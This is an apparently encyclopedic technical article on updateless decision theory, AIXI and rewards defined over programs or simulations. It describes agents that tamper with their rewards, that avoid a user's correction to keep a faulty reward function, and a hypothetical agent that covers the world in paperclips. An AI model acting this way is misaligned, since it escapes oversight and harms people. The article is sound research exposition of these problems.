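# Updateless decision theory and reinforcement learners whose rewards are defined over computations or simulations

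## Why an agent rewarded for what programs do would look for itself

In reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence system, the agent, learns to act so as to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, as with points in a game or a rating that a person types in. A designer can also define the reward over computations. The score might measure what happens in one simulated world, or it might be an average over all possible computer programs that gives short programs more weight. Mathematics determines what a program does, so it is unclear how the agent could raise such a score. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gave rise to the answer that the agent's choice makes a difference only where a program computes that choice. An agent with such a reward therefore has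 a reason to look for itself in programs.

### Agents, programs and the simplicity prior

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. For example, a chess policy contains a reply to every position, although one game visits only a few dozen.

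The environment can be a program that reads actions and writes observations and rewards. A program's execution history is everything that happens, step by step, when it runs, and this usually includes much more than the program prints. For example, a program that simulates a planet's weather might print nothing, but its execution history would still include the simulated storms.

An agent that does not know which program it is dealing with needs a way to weight the candidates. The standard choice is a simplicity prior, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Ray Solomonoff's version, the universal prior, comes from feeding a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) with fair coin flips and asking how likely each program is to turn up. For programs of 10 and 13 bits the weights are

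$$2^{-10} = 1/1{,}024$$
$$2^{-13} = 1/8{,}192$$

so the shorter program counts eight times as much. If the agent's observations ruled out every other program, these two would share the probability as 8/9 and 1/9.

Hutter joined this prior to forward planning and called the result AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that no computer can run exactly. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an AIXI agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles picks its action in cycle $k$ as follows:

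$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. Part of that sequence has already happened by cycle $k$, and any program that contradicts it drops out of the sum. AIXI is therefore updateful, meaning that it conditions its prior on what it has observed before it chooses. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. For each future cycle, the alternating maxima and sums take the best action and average over what the environment might return. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action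 with the highest total.

In this outside-input model of the world, the actions are an input to $U$ separate from $q$, and no program in the sum computes them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons without ever supposing that the game is simulating the player. The model is wrong when the agent is part of the world it is modeling.

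### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

The agent's predicament resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. Box A is transparent and holds \$1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and has left B empty otherwise. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time.

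Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it causes. The agent cannot change what is in B, so let $p$ be the probability that B is already full. Taking B alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ dollars, so taking both is better for every value of $p$.

Evidential decision theorists ask what the agent should expect given that it takes a particular action. Taking B alone is strong evidence that B is full, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000. The expected payoff of taking both is 0.01 × \$1,001,000 + 0.99 × \$1,000 = \$11,000.

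UDT also favours taking B alone, but for a different reason. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, defines UDT as following whichever policy has the highest expected value by the agent's prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what it has seen. Evidential reasoning and UDT recommend different choices if B is made of glass too. Suppose the predictor fills B when she expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would still leave A behind. An evidential reasoner who sees the million can infer nothing more from its choice, so it takes both boxes for \$1,001,000. The predictor foresees this, so such an agent nearly always finds B empty and averages \$11,000. A UDT agent values the policy "B alone if it is full, both if it is empty" at 0.99 × \$1,000,000 + 0.01 × \$1,000 = \$990,010, so it leaves the extra \$1,000 in A even when it can see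 that B is full.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) distinguishes two parts of UDT. One is policy choice, and the other is an account of what it means to suppose that the agent acts in a given way. A UDT agent supposes that its algorithm returns a certain output everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside an accurate predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own theory is closely related to UDT, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but if both work they must give the same answer to the same sum.

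In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer, because a defect of the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple evidential reasoner refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the defect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the lesion, unlike the predictor, does not evaluate the agent's decision, so the agent may as well smoke.

Many philosophers still take both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry, they argue that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that a rational person might well cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand even though the act of taking one box remains a mistake. This concession is useful to an agent's designer, who settles the whole policy before the agent meets any predictor. It is much less useful when the reward concerns programs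 as mathematical objects, because such a program does not start running on some date, so no designer can act early enough to cause its result. An agent that cares about those results needs some kind of dependence other than causation.

### From fixed results to a search for copies

Take a program without any inputs. Its code settles its result completely. A program that adds 6,288 and 1,048 returns 7,336, and no agent can make it return anything else. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, nonetheless argues that an agent can have a say in what some programs of this kind return, and uses Newcomb's problem as the illustration. In slightly changed form, the program runs:

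```
world():
    B = 1,000,000 if predictor() gives "one box", else 0
    A = 1,000 if agent() gives "two boxes", else 0
    return A + B
```

Here `agent()` is the agent's own algorithm. The code of `predictor()` looks nothing like it, but the two always give the same answer. Since `world()` has no inputs, it returns the same number every time. Assuming that the agent's algorithm returns "one box" implies that `world()` returns 1,000,000, and assuming "two boxes" implies that it returns 1,000. A program's result logically depends on the agent's algorithm when, as here, the result varies with what the algorithm is assumed to return. The agent's deliberation is one of the steps in the program's computation, not a change to the program, and the agent does not know the result until it has finished deliberating.

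Only one of the two assumptions can be true. If the agent takes one box, then "the algorithm gives two boxes" is mathematically false, and it is hard to say what would follow from assuming it. Nesov replies that the agent cannot normally prove in advance which option it will reject, so each looks consistent while it deliberates. This is plausible for the small example but incomplete as a general account. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory formalization existed, and Demski and Garrabrant still considered the problem open in 2019.

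If we grant logical dependence, the rest is arithmetic. Let $w_p$ be the fixed weight of program $p$, and let $R_p(\pi)$ be the reward it yields on the assumption that the agent's algorithm computes policy $\pi$. The agent wants the policy that maximizes

$$V(\pi) = \sum_p w_p R_p(\pi) = C + \sum_{p \in D} w_p R_p(\pi)$$

where $D$ is the set of programs whose reward varies with $\pi$. Every other program contributes the same amount whichever policy the agent picks, and $C$ is the total of those amounts. Adding a constant to every option never changes which option is best. Suppose that a 1-bit program, with weight 1/2, yields a reward of 100 regardless, while a 10-bit program that computes the agent's choice yields 10 under one policy and 4 under another. The totals are about 50.0098 and 50.0039. Almost all of the value comes from the short program, but the decision rests entirely on the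 long one.

A program belongs to $D$ only if it computes what the agent would do. A copy of the agent here means any part of a program that computes the agent's policy, whatever its code looks like, so `predictor()` is as much a copy as `agent()`. Containing a copy is necessary but not sufficient for membership in $D$, since a program might compute the agent's choice and then discard it. Some programs depend on only part of the agent's output. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, mentions a subroutine that returns only the first bit, and a program that calls it depends on that bit alone. The arithmetic also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. Dai allowed for preferences in which the value of events in one program depends on events in another, and an agent with such preferences could not always ignore the programs that lack a copy.

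A program's code doesn't mark the places where the agent's choice matters. An agent that scanned `world()` for its own source text would find `agent()` and miss `predictor()`. It would then treat the contents of B as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, and end up with 1,000. Nesov points out that a labelled input makes this worse, because an agent told "your action goes here" is tempted to overlook every other place where its choice matters. To decide, the agent therefore has to find its copies, using the definitions of the program and of itself to work out how the program depends on its choice.

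### Why the agent has to be inside

The argument fails for an agent that no program computes. The output of every program without inputs would then be the same whatever the agent's policy, so $D$ would be empty and all policies would tie. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the programs in its prior compute it. It avoids the tie only because its formula gives each program the actions as a separate input.

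An embedded agent is one that is computed by the world it acts in. Demski and Garrabrant characterize embedded agents more broadly, as agents that lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They add that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent may contain other copies of it. The narrower definition is enough for the argument above, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) states it formally: the environment is a computation that simulates the agent, among other things. For the argument to hold, the agent must also know enough about its own algorithm to recognize it elsewhere.

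Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give a reason to think that programs containing copies of an agent are common and short enough to matter. A program that contains two similar agents can use much of the same code for both, so it is shorter than a program with two unrelated agents and has more weight under a simplicity prior. They prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe. The theorem shows only that the amount is above zero, so it could still be small.

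### Where the idea came from

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It uses a simplicity prior over programs but places the agent outside them. Dai's post of 13 August 2009 proposed treating the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine, and letting the agent have preferences about how such programs run. The post did not yet use the name UDT, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In a later post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai leans towards interpreting the weights on possible worlds as how much we care about each of them. That interpretation suits an agent whose reward is an average over programs, since its designer has written the weights into the goal.

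Turning this argument into a full specification takes several steps. The designer has to specify which events in which execution histories count toward the reward, and has to place the agent inside the programs, which means giving up AIXI's outside input. The agent then needs a method for finding its copies, either by logical proof or by asking which computations a universe runs, and a rule for choosing one policy for all of them. Because the agent reasons about programs that contain it, its definition must allow it to predict itself without contradiction. The designer also needs to know what existing learning algorithms do when their environment runs copies of them. Finally, the prior gives weight to many programs that nobody chose, and some of those could change what the agent does.

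## Writing down a reward over programs or simulated worlds

A reward can depend on what reaches the agent's sensors, on the execution history of one chosen program, or on the histories of all programs. The designer's choice affects whether the agent can raise its reward by interfering with its own sensors, how much it cares about the physical world, and whether it has a well-defined goal.

### Reward as a received signal

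AIXI adds up whatever rewards arrive with its observations. *Universal Agents and Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post by Anja, compares these rewards to bars on a screen. The agent tries to make the bars as high as possible without connecting them to any pattern in its environment. If it found a way to raise them directly, it would have no reason to do the work that its designer wanted them to measure.

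Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. They illustrate it with a grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At time $t$ the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designer wants the first parameter to be 1 and the second to be −1, but the game starts with a faulty setting that rewards rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the tile where the user stands. Two other tiles flip the parameters between −1 and 1 whenever the agent steps on them. A standard reinforcement learner does best by setting both parameters to 1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

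An agent can also corrupt the reward function's input without changing the function itself. In another version of the game, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The camera covers four tiles, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It scores highest by filling the whole view with these pictures and walking to the goal.

Both kinds have real examples. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed the button that activated it and forgot to eat. Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard learner may have a reason to tamper, since one that already gets the highest reward everywhere has nothing to gain. But a more capable agent can find more ways to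 tamper, so the problem does not go away as agents improve.

Anja's remedy was to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a single number to the agent's entire sequence of actions and observations. Such a function can penalize actions that look like tampering. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of penalties, because the function still depends only on the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that a flawless list exists in principle if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the designer can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy exactly. But a designer who could write down such a policy would have little need for a learning agent.

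### Reward from one simulated world

The designer can put the score out of the agent's reach by defining it as a mathematical function of one program's execution history. John Conway's Game of Life is a convenient example. It is a grid of cells that are on or off, with a fixed rule that computes each cell's next state from its neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Kosoy, in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, describes an agent that lives in this grid and wants gliders. Its utility for a history $h$ is

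$$u(h) = \sum_t \beta^t g_t(h)$$

where $g_t(h)$ is the number of gliders at time $t$ in the region that the agent can influence, and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes later gliders count for less. The region grows by one cell in each direction per step, so the number of gliders in it can grow only roughly as $t^2$. The factor $\beta^t$ shrinks much faster than that, which keeps the total finite.

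This agent gains nothing by taping pictures to a lens, because the number of gliders is a fact about the program. Someone could still hack the physical computer that runs the simulation, but the computer would then be running a different program. The protection disappears if the designer defines the reward as whatever number that computer outputs, because the reward is then again a signal the agent receives. If the grid contains no copy of the agent, every policy earns the same reward.

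Simulation optimization sounds similar but is a different idea. Everitt and colleagues used the name in an early version of their work for what they now call current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts its own possible futures and scores all of them with its current reward function. At time $k$, it maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \theta_k)$ over future states $S_t$, while a standard learner would maximize the sum of $R(S_t; \theta_t)$. Flipping the parameter tiles gains it nothing, because it scores futures with its current parameters, not the flipped ones. But the simulated futures are forecasts of the agent's actual surroundings, so its objective concerns the physical world as much as any other agent's does.

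The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it considers that its later selves will use whatever reward function they have by then. In the grid game, an agent that considers this protects its faulty reward function by avoiding the user, and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Neither variant by itself prevents the trick with the camera, because the score still depends on what the camera shows.

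### Utility over the history of every program

A designer who does not know which program describes the agent's world cannot pick a single simulation. Dai's original proposal gave the agent a list of programs and a utility function over their execution histories. Mennen showed how to put such a function inside AIXI. The program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility should take both as its arguments. All the programs in the innermost sum of AIXI's formula print the same rewards, so the total reward can move inside that sum without changing anything. Mennen then replaces it with a utility $u$. In the notation used earlier for AIXI, the result is

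$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \sum_{q:\,q(a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 \dots o_m} u(q, a_1 \dots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

To evaluate $u$, the agent works out everything that happens in $q$ under those actions, including events that it could never observe.

Suppose in some program the action "collect" puts one real diamond in the goal area, while "tape" puts four pictures of diamonds on the camera lens. A reward that counts diamonds in the camera image is 1 for collecting and 4 for taping, whereas a utility that counts diamonds in the program's execution history is 1 and 0.

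Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading (stimulating its own reward). That is right about the sensors, but the difficulty now lies in $u$, which has to recognize a diamond in the history of any program, including programs with a physics that nobody has thought of. If $u$ mistakes something else for a diamond, the agent will produce that instead. Everitt and colleagues discuss a more practical relative of this design, due to Bill Hibbard, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. It has a smaller version of the same problem, because the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

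The formula is still updateful and keeps AIXI's outside input. For a UDT agent, the utility of program $p$'s history replaces $R_p(\pi)$ in the weighted sum $V(\pi)$.

### Making preferred bitstrings more probable

A 2011 LessWrong post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, had already noted that it is hard to write code that detects even a paperclip in the history of an arbitrary physics program, because nobody knows the true physics of our world. The post suggests that the designer instead pick a finite string of bits, such as a description of a paperclip's shape, and ask a UDT agent to make that string as probable as possible under the universal prior. This prior gives every finite string a probability equal to the total weight of the programs that print it.

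This probability is a mathematical quantity, but some of the programs in the sum compute the agent, so what they print can depend logically on its policy. For example, one program might simulate our physics, go to a certain place and print the data it reads there. If the agent arranges the matter in that place to spell out the string, the program prints the string. Suppose the physics and the reading procedure take $L$ bits, and the address of each of 1,024 places takes 10 more. Filling one place adds $2^{-(L+10)}$ to the string's probability, and filling them all adds $2^{-L}$. The post therefore predicts that the agent would cover the world with paperclip shapes, and would kill everyone if that helped. It warns against replacing the paperclip with a description of a happy brain, because an agent that succeeded at this would still sacrifice much else that people value.

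One commenter on the post doubted that the reading procedure could be short, because finding and interpreting a piece of memory in a simulated universe might take more data than specifying the universe and the memory's contents together. The commenter suggested trying to extract the memory of a computer built inside the Game of Life. The objection to the size of the effect is fair, but it doesn't remove the agent's motive, because programs that print the string regardless of the policy only add to the constant $C$.

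The argument about constants fails for some other goals that the post allows, because programs the agent cannot affect can determine what it prints. For example, a designer who wants a balance between paperclips and staples could tell the agent to minimize $|P(A) - P(B)|$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two strings. Suppose that programs without a copy of the agent contribute 0.010 to $P(A)$ and 0.013 to $P(B)$, and that the agent controls a program of weight 0.002, which can print either string. Printing $A$ leaves a gap of 0.001 and printing $B$ leaves a gap of 0.005, so the agent prints $A$. If the two fixed contributions were swapped, it would print $B$.

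### Looking for one kind of world in all the others

Kosoy combines the two approaches by keeping a utility function that describes what is valuable in one familiar world and letting the agent look for that world wherever it occurs. The idea first appeared in her work on measuring intelligence. Her later physicalist theory has a different way of determining which computations a universe runs.

In her formalism, a universe is an infinite sequence of bits, $x$. The universal prior assigns weights to sequences as it does to programs, and the agent maximizes its average utility under those weights. To extend the glider agent's goal to every universe, she fixes a code that matches each possible history of the grid with exactly one bit sequence. The code includes histories that break the Game of Life's rule, so every sequence decodes into some history. Most decode into noise, in which a cell's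 next state agrees with the rule only half the time.

Her utility function then counts gliders only among cells that obey the rule, and subtracts a penalty for cells that break it:

$$u(x) = \sum_t \beta^t \left[ g_t(h) - \gamma\, b_t(h) \right]$$

Here $h$ is the history that $x$ decodes into, $g_t(h)$ now counts gliders only among rule-abiding cells, $b_t(h)$ is the number of cells that break the rule at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Without these conditions, a glider-shaped patch of noise would count as much as a glider that moves.

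A reader of the post asked how this function could detect a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer. Kosoy answered that it doesn't have to, because some program simulates our universe, finds the computer and prints the cells in the required code. She expects this program to have significant weight, because a computer stores the cells in a fairly natural way and so the extra instructions should be short. The commenter on the 2011 post rejected this last assumption for bitstrings. Neither Kosoy nor the commenter measured the length of such a program.

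The choice of code is partly arbitrary. Kosoy argues that switching to another code changes the weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that translates between the two. If that program is 100 bits long, the factor could be as large as about $10^{30}$. In prediction, such a factor matters less as observations accumulate, but observations can't correct a reward in the same way, so the designer has to treat the code as part of the goal.

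The discount $\beta^t$ also reduces the weight of distant events less than it seems to. If $\beta$ is 1/2, a glider at step 1,024 is weighted by a factor of $2^{-1024}$. But another program, which might need only a few dozen extra bits, can run the same world and start printing at step 1,024, so that the glider appears at the very beginning of its output. Kosoy concludes that an agent with a steep discount would still care a lot about the distant future. Her conclusion depends on counting only what programs print. If the whole execution history counted, the program's hidden first 1,023 steps would count too.

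She suspects that a good description of human preferences would have a similar form, with people's innate picture of the world in place of the Game of Life. An agent with this utility function would care about both biological humans and brains simulated on computers, since both have a short translation into that picture. But nobody has written the picture down, and it would have to be much more complicated than a rule about cells.

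### Whether a mathematical goal leaves the physical world alone

An agent with a purely mathematical goal has a reason to act on its surroundings if the physical world is one of the programs that the goal refers to. The paperclip agent's goal is the probability of a string, but according to the 2011 post, it would use an internet connection to reshape the world. An agent with Kosoy's utility function would have a similar reason to build computers and fill them with gliders. Both arguments assume that a program can simulate our physics and that the agent can recognize itself in that program. If physics cannot be computed, no program in the prior simulates the agent's surroundings exactly, although some may approximate them well.

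An average over all programs automatically includes the ones that simulate our physics. To exclude them, the designer would have to identify which programs those are, which is as hard as finding paperclips inside them.

A reward that depends on one simulated world can make the agent indifferent to our world, if the simulation doesn't contain it. Such an agent may still be unsafe. It uses the same policy everywhere it is computed, and it picks that policy based on its results in the simulation. If the policy also controls a machine in a factory, any damage the machine does doesn't affect the reward.

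### Rewards without an average, and goals without a best policy

The sums in the preceding sections do not always have a value. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment, receives a number back and assigns a utility to each possible reply. He assumed that every computable environment consistent with the agent's data has a probability no lower than some positive computable bound. Under this assumption, a computable utility function has a finite expected value if and only if it is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

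*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to repeated interaction, where utility depends on the agent's whole sequence of perceptions. The utility need not be computable, as long as a computable procedure can find, for any target, a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If a similar procedure also exists for arbitrarily bad outcomes, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

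The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs returns. No computable function stays above $B(n)$ forever, since a program could use such a function to return a number larger than the maximum. The environments' probabilities have a computable lower bound, so the reciprocal of that bound is also computable. De Blanc constructs environments that fit all the data so far and give a reward of at least $B(n)$. For infinitely many of them, the reward exceeds the reciprocal of the environment's probability, so the product of reward and probability is at least 1. The expected reward is the sum of these products over all environments, so infinitely many such terms keep it from converging.

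De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the 2009 theorem, including a smaller set of environments and a utility that depends on something other than perceptions. A reward over execution histories is a utility of the second kind, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the same kind of growth can still make the sum over programs diverge. Suppose that each program that halts earns a reward of one unit for every step it runs. For large $n$, the longest-running $n$-bit program that halts takes far more than $2^n$ steps, so its reward multiplied by its weight of $2^{-n}$ exceeds 1, and the sum diverges. The constant $C$ would then be infinite, and adding it would no longer preserve the ranking of policies.

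De Blanc calls a bounded utility the simplest solution, and both Mennen and Kosoy assume one. If every program's utility lies between $-M$ and $M$, the average does too, because the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. The drawback is that an agent already close to the maximum has little left to gain from further successes, however large.

Even a bounded utility may leave the agent without a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it presses at step $t$. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing. Mennen gives a nearly identical example, in which the agent that follows his formula waits forever. The remedy is to require a continuous utility, which means that if a sequence of histories agrees with a limiting history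 for longer and longer, their utilities must approach the utility of that limit. In the button example they approach 1, while the limit is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility in their version of AIXI. Kosoy requires slightly less, allowing the utility to jump upward at the limit but not downward. For goals that are not continuous, Mennen suggests choosing at the start a policy within a tiny margin of the best possible value and never reconsidering.

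Programs that stop responding cause another problem. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so an agent like AIXI cannot remove them from its prior. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but carries an even chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. Rewards at step $t$ are multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If the agent treats silence as death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating silence as ignorance instead and assuming the worst rewards that the environment could have given. Here that is 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy. They concede that ignorance does not in itself justify such pessimism. Defining the reward over execution histories avoids part of this problem, since a program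 that prints nothing still has a history, but the designer must still decide what that history is worth.

### The three-program example

A prior with three relevant programs is enough to show how the choice of reward affects an agent. The agent sees the same single observation in every run and answers 0 or 1. The three programs are described below, and all others give zero reward.

| Program | Length | Weight | What happens in it | Reward |
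|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | Runs the agent once | 1 if the output is 0, otherwise 0 |
| P2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | Runs the agent twice on the same observation | 4 if both outputs are 1, otherwise 0 |
| P3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | Never runs the agent | 2 |

None of the programs sends the agent a reward signal. The agent has to work out from their code what each would pay under each policy. The two simplest policies have the values

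$$V(\text{always } 0) = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2 = 0.5$$
$$V(\text{always } 1) = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2 = 0.75$$

so always answering 1 is better. P3 adds 0.25 to both values and makes no difference to the choice. P1 has twice the weight of P2, but P2 pays four times as much. If the designer had defined the reward over P1 as the only simulated world, the agent would answer 0. With P3 as the only world, it would have no reason to prefer either answer.

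## What fails when the agent is modelled as standing outside the program

An agent that treats its action as an input from outside the program has no reason to look for copies of itself. In the three-program example, the agent therefore loses a third of the reward it could have had. A physical agent built the same way may also come to doubt that its outputs have any effect, or keep making plans for hardware it no longer controls.

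### Missing a copy in the three-program example

If the agent counts only the call in P1 as its own, it treats the results of P2's two calls as fixed but unknown, so it has to make assumptions about them.

| Assumed results of P2's calls | Expected value of answering 0 | Expected value of answering 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.00 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| At least one is 0 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

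Answering 0 is better by 0.25 in both rows, so the agent answers 0 whatever it assumes. But P2 runs the same algorithm on the same observation, so its calls return 0 as well, and the agent gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. A causal decision theorist reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem.

Recognizing only some of the copies does not reliably help. Suppose the agent recognizes P1's call and the first of P2's calls, and believes that the second returns 1 with probability $p$. Answering 0 earns 1/4 from P1, and answering 1 earns $\tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4p = p/2$ from P2, so the agent answers 1 only if $p$ is above 1/2. The second call returns whatever the agent answers, so it confirms the agent's expectation in either case. A pessimistic agent, with $p$ below 1/2, gets 0.5 and never sees evidence of its mistake.

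### A physical agent that doubts its outputs matter

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different failure in a LessWrong post, *AIXI and Existential Despair*. A computer inside an indestructible box runs an approximate version of AIXI. One wire carries the agent's inputs into the box and another carries its outputs to the world. The universe follows simple laws from a simple initial state, and specifying what passes along the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. The agent considers two models of its situation:

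- In Model 1, the agent's outputs set the voltage on the output wire, and everything else follows the laws of physics.
- In Model 2, the program ignores the agent's outputs. Physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box puts on the output wire.

Both models predict the agent's inputs perfectly. Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter, because it needs no instructions for feeding the agent's outputs into the simulated wire. A simplicity prior therefore gives it about $2^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{3010}$, times the weight of Model 1.

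In Model 2, every output leads to the same reward, so the model doesn't affect the agent's choice, just as P3 doesn't. If there were no other models, the agent would act as if Model 1 were true and behave sensibly. But many models fall between these two in length. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that the agent receives a large reward if it ever outputs the string 0011011000111010100. If this exception takes 100 bits to write, Model 3 has about $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent would output the string, receive no special reward, and move on to a model with another string, of which there are 524,288 of that length alone. Christiano doesn't expect exactly this behaviour, since other strange models would interfere, but he does expect the result to be arbitrary.

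One commenter replied that for every model in which a string earns a reward, there is another in which it receives an equal penalty, so the two cancel. Christiano had already called such a cancellation outlandishly unlikely. With weights like these, the strange models would have to cancel to within about one part in $10^{2980}$ before Model 1 could determine the agent's choice.

The size of the gap between Models 1 and 2 is easier to question. If feeding the outputs into the wire took only 50 bits, Model 3 would have less weight than Model 1. Commenters on the post agreed that a program that has already located the input wire needs substantially fewer bits to locate the output wire, but nobody has measured how many.

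### Whether actions cost anything

Another commenter objected that AIXI treats its own actions as given instead of predicting them. Hutter's original definition, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, has the agent assign probabilities only to percepts (observations and rewards), conditional on its past actions, so a program gains no weight by predicting what the agent will do. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) likewise notes that an environment "is not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts".

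This is right about the definition, but a free input only saves a program from having to generate the actions. The program must still specify where in a simulated universe they belong, and Model 1 needs its extra bits for that. Model 2 generates the actions without any added length, because the physics it simulates includes the agent's computer.

Which model is shorter depends on the world. One commenter imagined connecting the agent to a repeater that sends each output back as the next input. The program "print the last action" is far shorter than any simulation of physics, so an agent in that world would correctly learn that its outputs affect its inputs. Model 2 is shorter when a short law and a simple initial state generate everything, including the agent.

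The argument does not apply to exact AIXI, because no program, including Model 2, can compute AIXI's outputs. It does apply to computable approximations, provided that they can find something like Model 2. Christiano mentions that an approximation might still avoid the problem because it can easily check that Model 1 gives the right bit on the output wire, but to check Model 2 it would have to simulate itself, and it rarely has enough compute to do so. If the agent treated each unchecked bit as a coin flip, Model 2 would lose its whole advantage after 10,000 such bits.

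Christiano doubts that a designer could rely on this. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics gets all the unchecked bits right. An agent that can watch its own hardware would also see what causes the voltage on the wire. An agent that settled on Model 1 would expect the wire to follow that model whatever happened to the computer, so it would have no reason to protect the computer.

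The commenter who raised the objection concluded that the argument mainly concerns agents whose actions can be corrupted and agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A designer can remove the outside input by letting each program generate the whole interaction, including the agent's actions. Meulemans and colleagues describe the difference as one joint program for the agent and its environment in place of two separate ones. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the sequence of actions and percepts in the order in which they occur. Let $w_i$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $i$, and let $\nu_i(ha)$ be the probability that it gives to the history $h$ followed by action $a$. Once the agent supposes that it takes $a$, the hypothesis has weight

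$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(ha)}$$

so hypotheses that made the action likely gain weight. In AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

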